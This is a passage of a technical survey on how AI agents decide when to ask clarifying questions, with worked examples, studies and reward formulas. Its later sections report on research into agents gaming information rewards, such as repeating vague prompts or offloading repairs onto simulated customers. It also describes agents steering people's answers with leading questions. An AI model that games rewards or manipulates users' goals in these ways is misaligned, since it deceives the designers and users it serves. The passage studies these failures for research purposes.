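People's own questions provide evidence about relevance. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 cases from three technical help forums in which someone described a problem, another user asked for a missing detail, and the author supplied it. For each post, the system gathered ten candidate questions from that post and similar ones. It learned to treat the question that someone had really asked as useful and the other nine as useless. It scored each candidate *q* for a post *p* with

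EVPI(q | p) = Σ_a P(a | p, q) · U(p + a)

where *a* is a possible answer and U is the predicted usefulness of the post with that answer added. Despite the name, this is closer to V_post. Rao and Daumé subtract neither the value of the post as it stands nor any cost of asking, so the score can rank questions but can't determine whether any of them is worth asking.

Ten experts, working in pairs, judged the candidate questions for 500 posts. At least one expert in the pair considered the system's top question the best for 27.7% of posts, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that had the same information but didn't use the formula, and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers removed the question that someone had originally asked about each post, the differences between the neural systems were no longer significant. The formula's benefit was therefore modest, and may have come partly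 from helping the system recognise that question.

The experts' agreement on the best question was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement on whether a question was acceptable was 0.58. About 85% of the posts had more than two questions that both experts accepted. An agent collecting assessments will therefore get more consistent results by asking whether a question was acceptable than by asking whether it was the best one.

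The timing of human judgements matters, as well as what people judge. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that language models rarely ask for clarification because people rate each response as soon as it appears, when a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question. In their method, several simulated users mean different things by the same request. Each user replies to the clarifying question and receives a final answer, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Averaging over users with different meanings approximates V_post and reduces the influence of any one lucky or unlucky reply.

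The researchers trained three small models on factual questions and tested them on 1,960 more. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of expected answers it found.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, with training on immediate ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
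| Always ask, with training on final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Training on final answers beat training on immediate ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Some of the advantage of asking may be artificial, because GPT-4 played the users in the test and knew the right answers. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints could have remained. Asking raised the Llama 2 score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on unambiguous questions, which needed no clarification.

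Zhang and colleagues also trained models to choose between asking and answering. They preferred a direct answer when it satisfied as many users as a question did, which is equivalent to a penalty for asking that is above zero but smaller than any possible gain. The Llama 2 version answered directly 44% of the time and scored 24.3, hardly better than the 23.4 from choosing at random at the same rate. A separate predictor matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous more often (59% against 54%) but led to a slightly lower score of 23.9. To benefit from asking, a model has to make good use of the reply as well as recognise ambiguity.

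### What users' interruptions reveal

Users of deployed agents also give unrequested assessments whenever they interrupt or correct an agent. Most of the data concern programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one message. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let it act without approving each step, so their extra interruptions may reflect a different way of supervising the agent rather than more mistakes by the agent.

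Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of these interruptions may indicate a question that the agent should have asked. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which is a different kind of feedback. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

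Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments. Ruling that out would require checking what individual questions achieved.

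Independent data are less favourable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which the researchers note is far less often than Anthropic reported. Users interrupted more often, in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and they pushed back after about 46% of prompts. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently, so neither figure can safely be applied to all agents.

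The 46% is also uncertain because a language model labelled the messages. It correctly distinguished pushback from other messages in 79 of 100 test cases. If it made errors at the same rate on all the messages, the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 67%, depending on which way the errors go. Also, not every correction means the agent should have asked something. A programmer who reports a crash is pointing out a bug, and asking the programmer a question might not have prevented it.

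An agent could use records of who makes which decisions to help guess which questions are relevant. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. An agent could start by assuming that people care more about planning questions. It would still need to consider the stakes, since changing the wrong file can do more damage than choosing the wrong plan.

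Some useful feedback fits none of the three ingredients. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examines sessions in which a person steered coding agents that were trying to speed up programs for graphics chips. The agents asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which offered the option of stopping or accepting the current result. Every large improvement followed a question from the person that sent the agents to a different part of the problem or challenged a limit they had claimed, and none followed a message that supplied missing information. The person's questions gave the agents more actions to consider. This is one case study, but it suggests adding an open question to the assessments, such as "What else should it have considered?"

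### A procedure for correcting the estimates

A designer can combine these parts into one procedure. The studies described here test some of the parts, but none tests the whole procedure.

1. Before each decision, the agent logs its belief, the action it would take now, the replies it expects, and the predicted gain and cost of each question. It does this even when it decides not to ask.
2. In a small random share of cases, say 5%, it asks although its estimate is against it, and logs that the choice was random.
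3. Once the right action is known, the system scores the action the agent took and the one it would have taken without asking. The difference is the realised gain.
4. For a random sample of questions, people assess the three ingredients. They see what the agent knew at the time, and judge whether any reply could change what should be done before they see the actual reply.
5. The designer corrects each ingredient separately, then fits a line from predicted gain to realised gain to remove the error that remains.
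6. The designer tests the correction on later cases, including people whose data played no part in the fitting. The correction stays only if it raises the average score after costs.

Correcting the belief in step 5 is the same calibration problem that any agent using probabilities has, so the designer can use the same kind of fitted curve. The cost correction can follow *BusyBody*. For relevance, the designer can adjust how reliable the agent assumes each source is and how bad it assumes each mistake is.

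Realised gains are very noisy. When the assistant consults the colleague who is right 80% of the time, it gains 10 points in 24% of cases, loses 10 in 14%, and neither gains nor loses in the rest. The average gain is 1 point but the standard deviation is 6.1, so it takes about 150 cases to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.5. This is a good reason to correct the inputs to the estimate separately. If the assistant's initial belief is right, the value of the opinion is 10*r* − 7, where *r* is how often the colleague is right. Estimating *r* and then applying the formula gives the same precision with fewer than half as many cases.

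Suppose the fitted line shows that realised gains average 0.4 times the predicted ones, and each question takes 1 point off the score. The agent should then ask only when the predicted gain is above 2.5, instead of above 1. A question with a predicted gain of 2 has a corrected gain of 0.8, so skipping it raises the score by 0.2 points on average. The correction changes only decisions about questions with predicted gains between 1 and 2.5. The test in step 6 should therefore measure the score as well as the accuracy of the predictions, because accuracy could improve a great deal without changing any decision.

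### Why the best-looking question disappoints

An agent that picks the question with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate that value, even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose five questions are each truly worth 1 point, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of the five errors averages 1.16, so the highest estimate averages about 2.16. If asking a question takes 1.5 points off the agent's score, the agent will usually ask and lose a net half a point each time.

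Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, named this effect and showed that a decision maker should expect to be disappointed by the option with the highest estimate. In their example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each truly worth 0, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The effect grows with the number of options, so an agent that drafts more questions to find a better one also needs a larger correction. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper's figures, confirm that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart. When one question is clearly the best, luck has less influence on which question gets the highest estimate.

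The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. Suppose that, across questions of a given kind, the true gain *v* is normally distributed with mean *m* and variance τ². The agent's estimate *x* is the true gain plus an independent error with mean 0 and variance σ². Bayes' rule then averages *m* and *x*, weighting each by one over its variance:

E(v | x) = (m/τ² + x/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

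Multiplying top and bottom by τ²σ² and rearranging gives

E(v | x) = m + k · (x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In the example of five equal questions, the true values don't vary, so τ² and *k* are both 0 and every corrected estimate is 1. If the true values have a variance of 1, like the errors, *k* is one half. The highest of the five estimates then averages 2.64, while that question's true value averages 1.82, as the formula predicts. Choosing the maximum adds no further bias, because each corrected estimate is the best prediction given all the agent's estimates.

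If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change their order, but it can change whether the top-ranked question is worth asking. If some are noisier than others, shrinking can also change the order. With *m* = 1 and τ² = 1, an estimate of 3 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 1.4. An estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 1.8, so the agent should ask the question with the lower original estimate.

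A designer can calculate *k* directly from the log. It is the slope of the line in step 5, because the covariance between true gains and estimates is τ² and the variance of the estimates is τ² + σ². A designer could also have the language model estimate the same question several times and use the variance of its answers as σ², but this would miss errors the model makes every time, such as trusting an unreliable colleague. These errors often affect all five candidates together, and only a comparison with outcomes can reveal them.

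### Questions the agent never asked

The log contains replies only to questions the agent asked, so, as with overconfident beliefs, it can't show which kinds of question the agent undervalues. Rao and Daumé had a related problem because their system treated every question that nobody had asked as useless. They acknowledge that many of these questions were good, and the experts' judgements support this.

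The random questions in step 2 supply the missing data on cases where the assistant would not have asked. Suppose it decides against asking in 1,000 bookings, but asks anyway in 50 of them, picked at random. If 15 travellers name a different ticket from the one it would have booked, each of the 50 stands for 20 bookings, so the assistant would have got about 300 of the 1,000 wrong. Asking was therefore worth about 3 points per booking. With only 50 cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 1.7 and 4.3, but that is enough to show that an estimate of 0.5 was much too low. Where a mistake would be serious, the designer should not also make the agent randomly skip questions it would have asked, such as whether to delete files.

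Random questions don't help with people who never give feedback. A user who finds an agent unbearable may close the program. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could affect the success ratings in their logs, which average 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions were missing from the logs because the user gave up, and these deserved a score of 0, the true average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2.

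The same kind of calculation works for assessments. Suppose the assistant requests 100 and receives 60, of which 45 are favourable. Approval is 75% among the responses, but across all 100 requests it could be anywhere from 45%, if every traveller who didn't respond was annoyed, to 85%, if they were all content. *BusyBody* narrows the range by assuming that anyone who ignored a prompt while typing or talking was busy. This is plausible for interruptions but would be riskier for relevance, where silence could mean almost anything.

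Some people also give feedback more readily than others. In Anthropic's study of expertise, one sign of success was the user confirming they had got what they wanted. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may direct agents well, but may also just be more likely to say when they are satisfied. An agent that pools everyone's assessments could end up mainly serving the people who comment most.

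### What assessors reward

Even people who do respond may reward something other than the value of information. How far we can trust their judgements depends partly on whether people seek information according to its value. *Dynamic Representation of the Subjective Value of Information* (Kobayashi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a betting game. Participants guessed which of two jars some beads came from. In one jar, 60% of the beads were of one kind, and in the other, 60% were of the other kind. A correct bet on one of the jars paid more. After seeing 20 or 30 beads and one extra, participants could draw more for 0.1 points each.

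Someone who only wanted to identify the jar would draw most often when they had seen equal numbers of the two kinds of bead, while someone who wanted to maximise their winnings would draw most often when they had seen five more beads favouring the low-paying jar than the high-paying one. At that point the low-paying jar is about 7.6 times as likely, but the other jar's larger prize makes the two bets almost equally attractive, so another bead could easily change the choice. Participants' draws shifted towards this second pattern, as the value of information predicts.

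*Bayes-Adaptive Information Gathering* (Lidayan and Acerbi, 2025) also reports a preliminary finding that a model based on the value of information predicted people's choices better than models in which people seek information for its own sake. By contrast, Markant and Gureckis found that information gain explained students' choices better than expected savings did. People seem to respond to the value of information, especially when they pay for it themselves and the rewards are clear, but they don't calculate it exactly.

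By contrast, an assessor who rates a question afterwards usually gives up nothing to do so, and the rating doesn't affect any reward. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the theory leaves out motives such as curiosity and the pleasure of anticipation. Both could raise a rating. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of an assistant that offers help unprompted, some participants used it to learn something new, and most didn't find it disruptive. An interesting question may get a good rating even if no reply could improve the decision.

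A designer can check whether people's ratings reflect relevance by including a few questions known to be worthless. If no drink is on offer and travellers still rate "tea or coffee?" as highly as a question about the ticket, their ratings reflect how pleasant a question is. The designer should then estimate relevance from how much the answers improved the system's results, and use people's ratings mainly to estimate how burdensome a question is to answer, which they know better than anyone else.

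Hindsight leads people to mark down sound questions whose replies changed nothing. Showing assessors the situation without the reply removes this bias from new assessments. To measure how much it has affected old ones, the designer can show the reply to a random half of the assessors, hide it from the rest, and compare the two groups' approval rates.

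## Training agents on information rewards, and how the rewards are gamed

An agent that calculates the value of each question has to call its model many times before every decision. A developer can instead train the model to ask good questions directly, usually by reinforcement learning. Calculation can still do better, as when REVOIR satisfied more of a user's preferences than a model fine-tuned to ask questions. A trained agent avoids the extra calls, but what it learns depends on which behavior is rewarded.

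The simplest reward comes only at the end of the task, for example 1 if the agent booked the right ticket and 0 if it didn't. This rewards the result the designer wants but gives the agent little evidence about which of its questions helped.

### Why a final score teaches little about questions

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results. An attempt *i* with reward R_i gets the advantage

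A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes everything the agent wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If the assistant asks the traveller which ticket they need, then asks about drinks, and books the right ticket, both questions get equal credit. If it asks the same two questions but enters the wrong date, both get equal blame.

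When every attempt at a task earns the same reward, as when all of them fail, the advantages are all zero and the agent learns nothing. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in training, all five attempts earned the same reward in 31% to 42% of groups on two collections of tasks with simulated users. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, the figure was 76% to 81%. The τ²-Bench figure is about what one would expect on hard tasks, since an agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails five attempts in a row with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%.

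The final score also depends on whether the agent uses the answer. An assistant that follows the traveller's reply gains 3 points, but one that follows it only one time in ten gains 0.3 points on average. If asking loses 0.5 points, training teaches the second assistant to stop asking. It then has no replies to practise on, so it never learns to use them.

In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this trap information self-locking. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, rewarding only final results. In one task, MediQ, the agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a medical question about the case. Rewards rose during training, but the agent's questions didn't draw out more information. The researchers then kept the questions fixed and had a stronger model or a hand-written rule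 interpret the answers. Informative questions now correlated much more strongly with high rewards, so the agent's poor use of the answers had been hiding the questions' value.

A further test replaced every patient's answer with "Unknown". This lowered accuracy from 41% to 31% before training, and from 61% to 56% after it. Training therefore added 25 percentage points when the answers were withheld and 20 when they were real, which suggests that the agent mainly learned to answer better from the opening description of the case. That is useful, but it isn't progress in asking questions. The paper's main results put accuracy after ordinary training on this task at 50.5% for one model and 63.5% for the other, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

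Zou and colleagues also give a mathematical account. Let *I* measure how informative the agent's questions are and *C* how well it uses the answers. When both are low, and under several technical assumptions, one training step of size η can improve them by at most about

ΔI ≤ η · α · C

ΔC ≤ η · (β₁ · I + β₂ · C)

where α, β₁ and β₂ are constants that depend on the problem. An agent that barely uses answers (*C* near zero) can barely improve its questions, and poor questions in turn slow its progress in using answers. It can escape, but only after many steps.

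Their remedy, AReW, labels the steps within each attempt. A question gets +1 if the reply contained something new and −1 if it didn't. After each reply the agent states its confidence in the possible answers, and this step gets +1 if confidence in the right answer rose and −1 if it fell. Within each attempt, training then raises the advantage of the +1 steps and lowers that of the −1 steps by the same total amount, so the agent gets no bonus just for asking more. With both kinds of label, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 21% to 42% on a hard troubleshooting task, and from 18% to 80% on a task of inferring a user's preferences.

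The researchers then flipped some of the labels at random. On the preference task, the success rate was 40% with 10% of the labels flipped, 65% with 20%, 31% with 30%, 22% with 40% and 30% with 50%. Flipping half the labels removes all their information, so the theory predicts no benefit, yet the agent still did 12 points better than with ordinary training. Chance differences between training runs may therefore explain some of the method's smaller gains, but they are unlikely to explain the rise to 80%.

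### Paying for progress towards the user's goal

AReW's labels only distinguish good steps from bad ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) give each question a reward based on how much the answer helps a model guess what the user wants. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as a clarifier that works alongside another agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier either stays silent or asks the user one question.

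During training, the researchers have the user's true goal, *G*, as a written text of *L* tokens. A model calculates the probability of that text from the conversation so far, *x*, and again after adding the question *Q* and the answer *A*. The reward is the rise in log probability per token:

R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking how the customer wants to pay revealed the card number and raised the average log probability of the goal's tokens from −3.265 to −2.615, for a reward of 0.65. Each token became about 1.9 times as likely on average. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange again earned −0.05, less than the zero for staying silent.

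If the model's probabilities are right, the average of this reward over possible goals and answers is the expected information gain, apart from the division by *L*. The reward therefore ignores the stakes and weights parts of the goal by their length. For example, a long card number takes up many tokens even if the agent could have looked it up, while the choice between a refund and an exchange may take only one. The reward also includes no penalty for asking, so any question that is expected to add a little information scores higher than asking nothing.

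Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 retail conversations from τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. They tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the agent, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
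| Trained on a language model's ratings of question quality | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the information reward | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states the full goal at the start | 20% | 16% | 18% | 0 |

The clarifier trained on ratings did worse on average than no clarifier, which fits the idea that a question can look good without helping. But the tests are small. The clarifier trained on the information reward beat no clarifier by about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks, and the one trained on ratings fell behind only in the airline tests, by fewer than five tasks. The gains are modest partly because this agent failed 82% of the time even when the user told it everything (last row), so missing information didn't cause most of its failures. Across five different agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%.

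In another comparison, they left out the second term of the reward, log P(G | x), and average success fell to 12.8%. This is puzzling because that term is the same for every question the clarifier might ask at a given point, and the training method, a variant of GRPO, compares each question's reward with the group's average. Subtracting a constant can't change that comparison. The drop may come from the way this version scored silence, or from chance.

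### Paying for answers that change the next action

The method in *InfoPO* doesn't need to know the user's goal. It rewards a question according to how much the answer affected what the agent did next. Suppose the agent receives an answer *o* after a conversation *h* and then takes an action *a*, which is *L* tokens long. The system calculates the probability the agent gave to that action, then calculates it again with the answer replaced by the words "No information found":

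r = (1/L) · [log π(a | h, o) − log π(a | h, masked answer)]

If the traveller says "cheap", the assistant might book the cheap ticket with probability 0.95, compared with 0.10 when the answer is masked. For a one-token action, the reward for the question would be log(0.95/0.10), about 2.25. If the assistant would have done the same thing with the answer masked, the reward is close to zero.

Kong and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information between the answer and the next action, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. However, the proof compares the agent's action with its average behaviour over all the answers it might have received, while training compares it with behaviour after the placeholder "No information found", which makes the average reward at least as high as the mutual information. If a user replies "OK" to everything, the replies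 contain no information, but the agent may still earn a reward by acting differently than it would after the placeholder. Other placeholders changed the average by at most 6.4%, so the exact wording seems to matter little, but comparing placeholders can't detect a bias they all share.

Neither this reward nor the one that Deng and colleagues use equals the value of information. Suppose the booking assistant always books whichever ticket the reply names. The table gives the average of each reward in bits, using exact probabilities and ignoring the division by length. The figure for the second reward is the mutual information from the proof.

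| Who names the ticket | Change in expected score from following the reply | Reward for progress towards the goal | Reward for changing the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 80% colleague | 1 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 70% colleague | 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Coin toss | −2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The goal-based reward ranks the sources correctly here, although it also rewards asking for the 70% colleague's worthless opinion. The action-based reward ranks them backwards, because a less reliable source gives less predictable replies, and an assistant that obeys them acts less predictably too. As with the noisy television, the assistant earns reward for unpredictability unrelated to the goal.

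Kong and colleagues therefore combine it with the final result. The total advantage is

A = A_outcome + β · g · A_info, where g = 1 / (1 + e^(s/T))

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the final rewards within the group, β sets the overall weight of the information reward, and *T* sets how quickly the gate *g* closes as *s* rises. If all attempts do equally well or badly, *s* is 0 and *g* is at its maximum of 0.5. If one attempt in five succeeds, *s* is 0.4. With *T* = 0.5, which the researchers used for two of their three task collections, *g* then falls to about 0.31. On τ²-Bench they set *T* to 0.05, so a single success practically switches the information reward off. The information reward thus provides a training signal when the final results provide none, but it also has the most influence when there are no differences in outcome to correct it.

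Rewarding final results is essential. Kong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and averaged their scores over 13 measures. With the information reward alone, Qwen3-4B scored 0.319, slightly below its 0.326 before training. With the information reward, the reward for final results and the gate, it scored 0.481. For Qwen2.5-7B, removing the gate lowered the score from 0.455 to 0.400, a little below the best competing method's 0.410.

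The paper's headline result is a relative gain of 14% to 16% over other methods based on GRPO. For Qwen3-4B, the method's average score of 0.481 is 16% above the best competitor's. For Qwen2.5-7B, its lead is 11% over the best competitor and about 15% over the other two. The average mixes success rates with accumulated points, so one environment with scores near 1.9 supplies about a third of it. The clearest improvement for Qwen2.5-7B was in writing code with a simulated colleague, where the model completed 43% of tasks instead of 35%. On τ²-Bench, the method led by only about one percentage point.

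### How agents game the rewards

An agent games a reward when it earns the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Deng and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures. Their simulated user was a language model prompted with a goal and told to reveal it gradually. When the clarifier asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the simulated user revealed the next part of the goal. Each reply earned a high reward because it made the true goal more probable, so the clarifier soon learned to repeat such questions without having to work out what was missing.

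Deng and colleagues responded by writing a stricter user simulator for training. It answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", and gives details only when the question is specific and relevant. They tested with the original, cooperative version, so their reported success rates come from a simulated user that also gives details in response to vague questions.

An agent trained with the stricter simulator, which never answers open questions, will learn not to ask them, even when only an open question could reveal something like a cancelled trip. A penalty for each question would discourage endless repetition and still leave room for one open question at the start.

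Kong and colleagues checked whether their own method had the same problem. They compared targeted questions, which ask for a specific item such as an order number, with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?"

| Measure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top tenth of turns by information reward | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the same turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
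| Average information reward, targeted | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average information reward, generic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, generic questions earned more reward than targeted ones and conversations grew longer, as one would expect if the agent were gaming the reward. The gate largely prevented this, though generic questions still earned more than half as much as targeted ones. The test also can't detect precise but useless questions. For example, asking for a phone number the agent doesn't need counts as targeted and earns a reward if the reply changes what the agent does next.

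Rewarding only final results doesn't rule out gaming either. In Zou and colleagues' customer-service test, the agent could fix some phone problems with the company's tools and others by telling the user what to do. During ordinary training, it increasingly told the user to make repairs and used its own tools less. The simulated customer would carry out a long list of repairs without complaint, and the reward didn't penalise the agent for asking. This solved some tasks, but those that needed the company's tools remained hard. AReW gave credit for useful tool calls and raised the average reward after 70 training steps from 0.20 to 0.50.

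### Rewards that look ahead to the final answer

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues combine a reward for information with an estimate of what that information will contribute to the final answer. They removed parts of 4,930 real requests to a commercial assistant, so they knew exactly what was missing from each. A simulated user reveals a missing detail only if the agent asks about it.

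The researchers mapped out possible conversations in advance. At each point, a language model that could see the missing details proposed several questions, the simulator answered them, and each useful answer led to a new point on the map. Conversations that had uncovered the same details in a different order met at the same point. Each useful question then got an immediate reward for the number of new details it revealed, up to a cap:

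R_now = α · min(details revealed, cap)

The cap keeps one very productive question from dominating training. It also limits the reward an agent can get from a single catch-all question, although that isn't its stated purpose.

To this they added a lookahead value. From the point that a question leads to, the system follows several sampled paths to the end of the conversation and averages

quality of the final answer − λ · number of questions

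Quality means how well the answer covers what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions. This part of the reward comes much closer to net value than the rewards in the other two papers, because it includes the final result and a penalty for asking. It also accounts for later steps, so a question can earn credit for making a later one useful. But it averages over sampled paths rather than the best ones available, so it can undervalue a question that helps only with a clever follow-up.

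The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with both parts of the reward and with each part alone. In some test requests, only the user's intent was unclear, while others also lacked many details.

| Reward used in training | Intent unclear: answer quality | Items found per question | Details missing too: answer quality | Items found per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
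| Immediate reward only | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Lookahead only | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

An agent trained only to find missing items found almost as many per question as the full version, but its final answers were worse by 0.06 to 0.07. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent can be good at collecting information and still miss what matters most for the answer.

With both parts, the model asked a question on 88% to 91% of incomplete requests, up from about 2% before training, and on only 5% of complete ones. Answer quality rose from 0.49 to 0.64 when the intent was unclear and from 0.38 to 0.67 when details were missing too. It also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked anything, so some of the improvement must come from how the model writes its answers.

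### How far the results carry over to people

All four papers tested their agents with simulated users or fixed rules. Zhang, Bao and colleagues say that their gains are probably an upper limit, because their simulator cooperates. Real people give partial answers, change the subject and refuse to elaborate, and their preferences may change during the conversation. To check that their incomplete requests needed clarifying, the researchers had two people judge 100 of them. The judges wanted a clarifying question at least 96% of the time, but they also saw the complete requests, so they knew what was missing. Someone who saw only the incomplete request might have been content to guess.

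Simulated users also don't get tired, so an agent can't learn from them how much its questions burden people. If the designer sets the penalty for asking questions too low, the agent may do very well in simulation but exhaust real users.

Kong and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained their agent with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user, then switched to the stronger GPT-4.1 without changing the agent. Success on τ²-Bench rose from 17.3% to 21.5%, a gain of 4.2 points, whereas the method's lead over its best competitor there was only about one point. On the other two benchmarks, the switch raised scores by at most 0.022. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent is robust to different users, and it did cope with a new one. But both users were language models from the same company following a script, and replacing them with a person would be a much larger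 change.

A more capable model doesn't necessarily simulate users more realistically. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, found that GPT-5 and a very large Qwen model were barely more convincing as users than a model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 and the Qwen model wrote wordy, cautious messages, as an assistant would. The researchers trained the smaller model to write messages that a judge model couldn't tell from a real person's. They then showed people a user's earlier messages and asked which of two replies the user had written. In chat conversations, people picked the trained model's reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had only learned to copy real messages. In Reddit discussions, they picked the trained model's reply 50% of the time.

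A rate above 50% means that people found the imitation more convincing than the real message. In early experiments, the judge model also rated some imitations as more human than the human replies, so Wang and colleagues capped the reward at 5 on the judge's 7-point scale. The reward used to train a better simulator can therefore be gamed too. The test also measures only whether a message could pass for a particular person's. An agent learning to ask questions needs a simulator that is realistic in other ways, such as what the user knows, how often they are mistaken and when they lose patience.

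These methods fail for reasons that don't depend on how realistic the users are. With people or simulators, an agent learns nothing from a group of identical results, and an agent rewarded for changing its mind is rewarded even when bad advice changes it. The habit of asking early for a specific missing detail probably transfers to real users too, since it helps with anyone who knows the answer. The size of the gains and the right number of questions are much less certain.

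A developer can make the simulation harder by training with a mixture of simulated users, including some who answer vaguely, some who are wrong and some who leave after the third question. The developer still has to choose how common each type is. A small trial with real users can supply those proportions and show whether the questions that earned the most reward in training improve the results for people.

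## Agents that influence the answers or stop asking

In those training experiments, the researchers fixed the simulated users' goals in advance, so no question could change them. Real people often make up their minds as they answer, and the wording of a question can affect what they decide. An agent whose goal depends on the answers may therefore have a reason to influence those answers. A different problem is that as an agent becomes more certain of what people want, it expects to gain less from consulting them, even when its certainty is mistaken. Both problems can occur even if the agent's calculations are correct.

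### When a question can change the goal

Suppose the traveller needs the flexible ticket with probability 0.7, as before, and otherwise needs the cheap one. Booking the flexible ticket for a traveller who needs it scores 10. Booking the cheap ticket for a traveller who needs that one scores only 6 on average, because the cheap fare often sells out. A wrong ticket scores 0. If the assistant doesn't ask, it books the flexible ticket and scores 7 on average. A neutral question raises this to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so it is worth 1.8 points.

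The assistant could instead ask, "You'd like to be able to change your plans, wouldn't you?" Out of 100 travellers, the 70 who need the flexible ticket say yes, but so do 25 of the 30 who need the cheap one. The leading question improves only five bookings, so it is worth 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 points.

If the designer defines the right ticket as whichever one the traveller chooses when asked, every yes counts as a need for the flexible ticket. The leading question then scores 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8, a point more than the neutral one, so the assistant will prefer it. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the general problem that an agent that updates its values in response to what it observes is selecting its future values.

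In an online exchange about Armstrong's work on learning reward functions, one side proposed that an agent should ask people about the cases with the highest value of information, which would help people sort out their preferences without manipulating them. The other side objected that some series of questions might lead people to agree to a life of drugged, mindless pleasure. Because so much would depend on the answers, these questions would have a very high value of information, and the agent would have a reason to look for them.

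The first side replied that an agent gains nothing by asking a question whose answer it can predict. If it expects a yes, it should already believe yes. An agent that updates correctly can't expect any series of questions to push its beliefs in a particular direction, because its expected posterior equals its prior.

This reply is right if the answers are evidence about a fixed fact, such as what the traveller needs, but not if the system treats an answer as permission. In that case, an assistant certain of hearing "yes" learns nothing from the leading question, but it still needs that answer before it can count the 10 points. The proposal's defender also conceded that the method fails if the agent is already confident but wrong about what people want.

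### Conditions on learning a goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns this distinction into two formal conditions. The agent in the paper learns its reward function, *R*, while also trying to earn reward. A learning process assigns a probability to each possible *R*, given the full history *h* of the agent's actions and observations.

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The right reward function must depend only on which environment μ the agent is in, so that the history matters only as evidence about μ:

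P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

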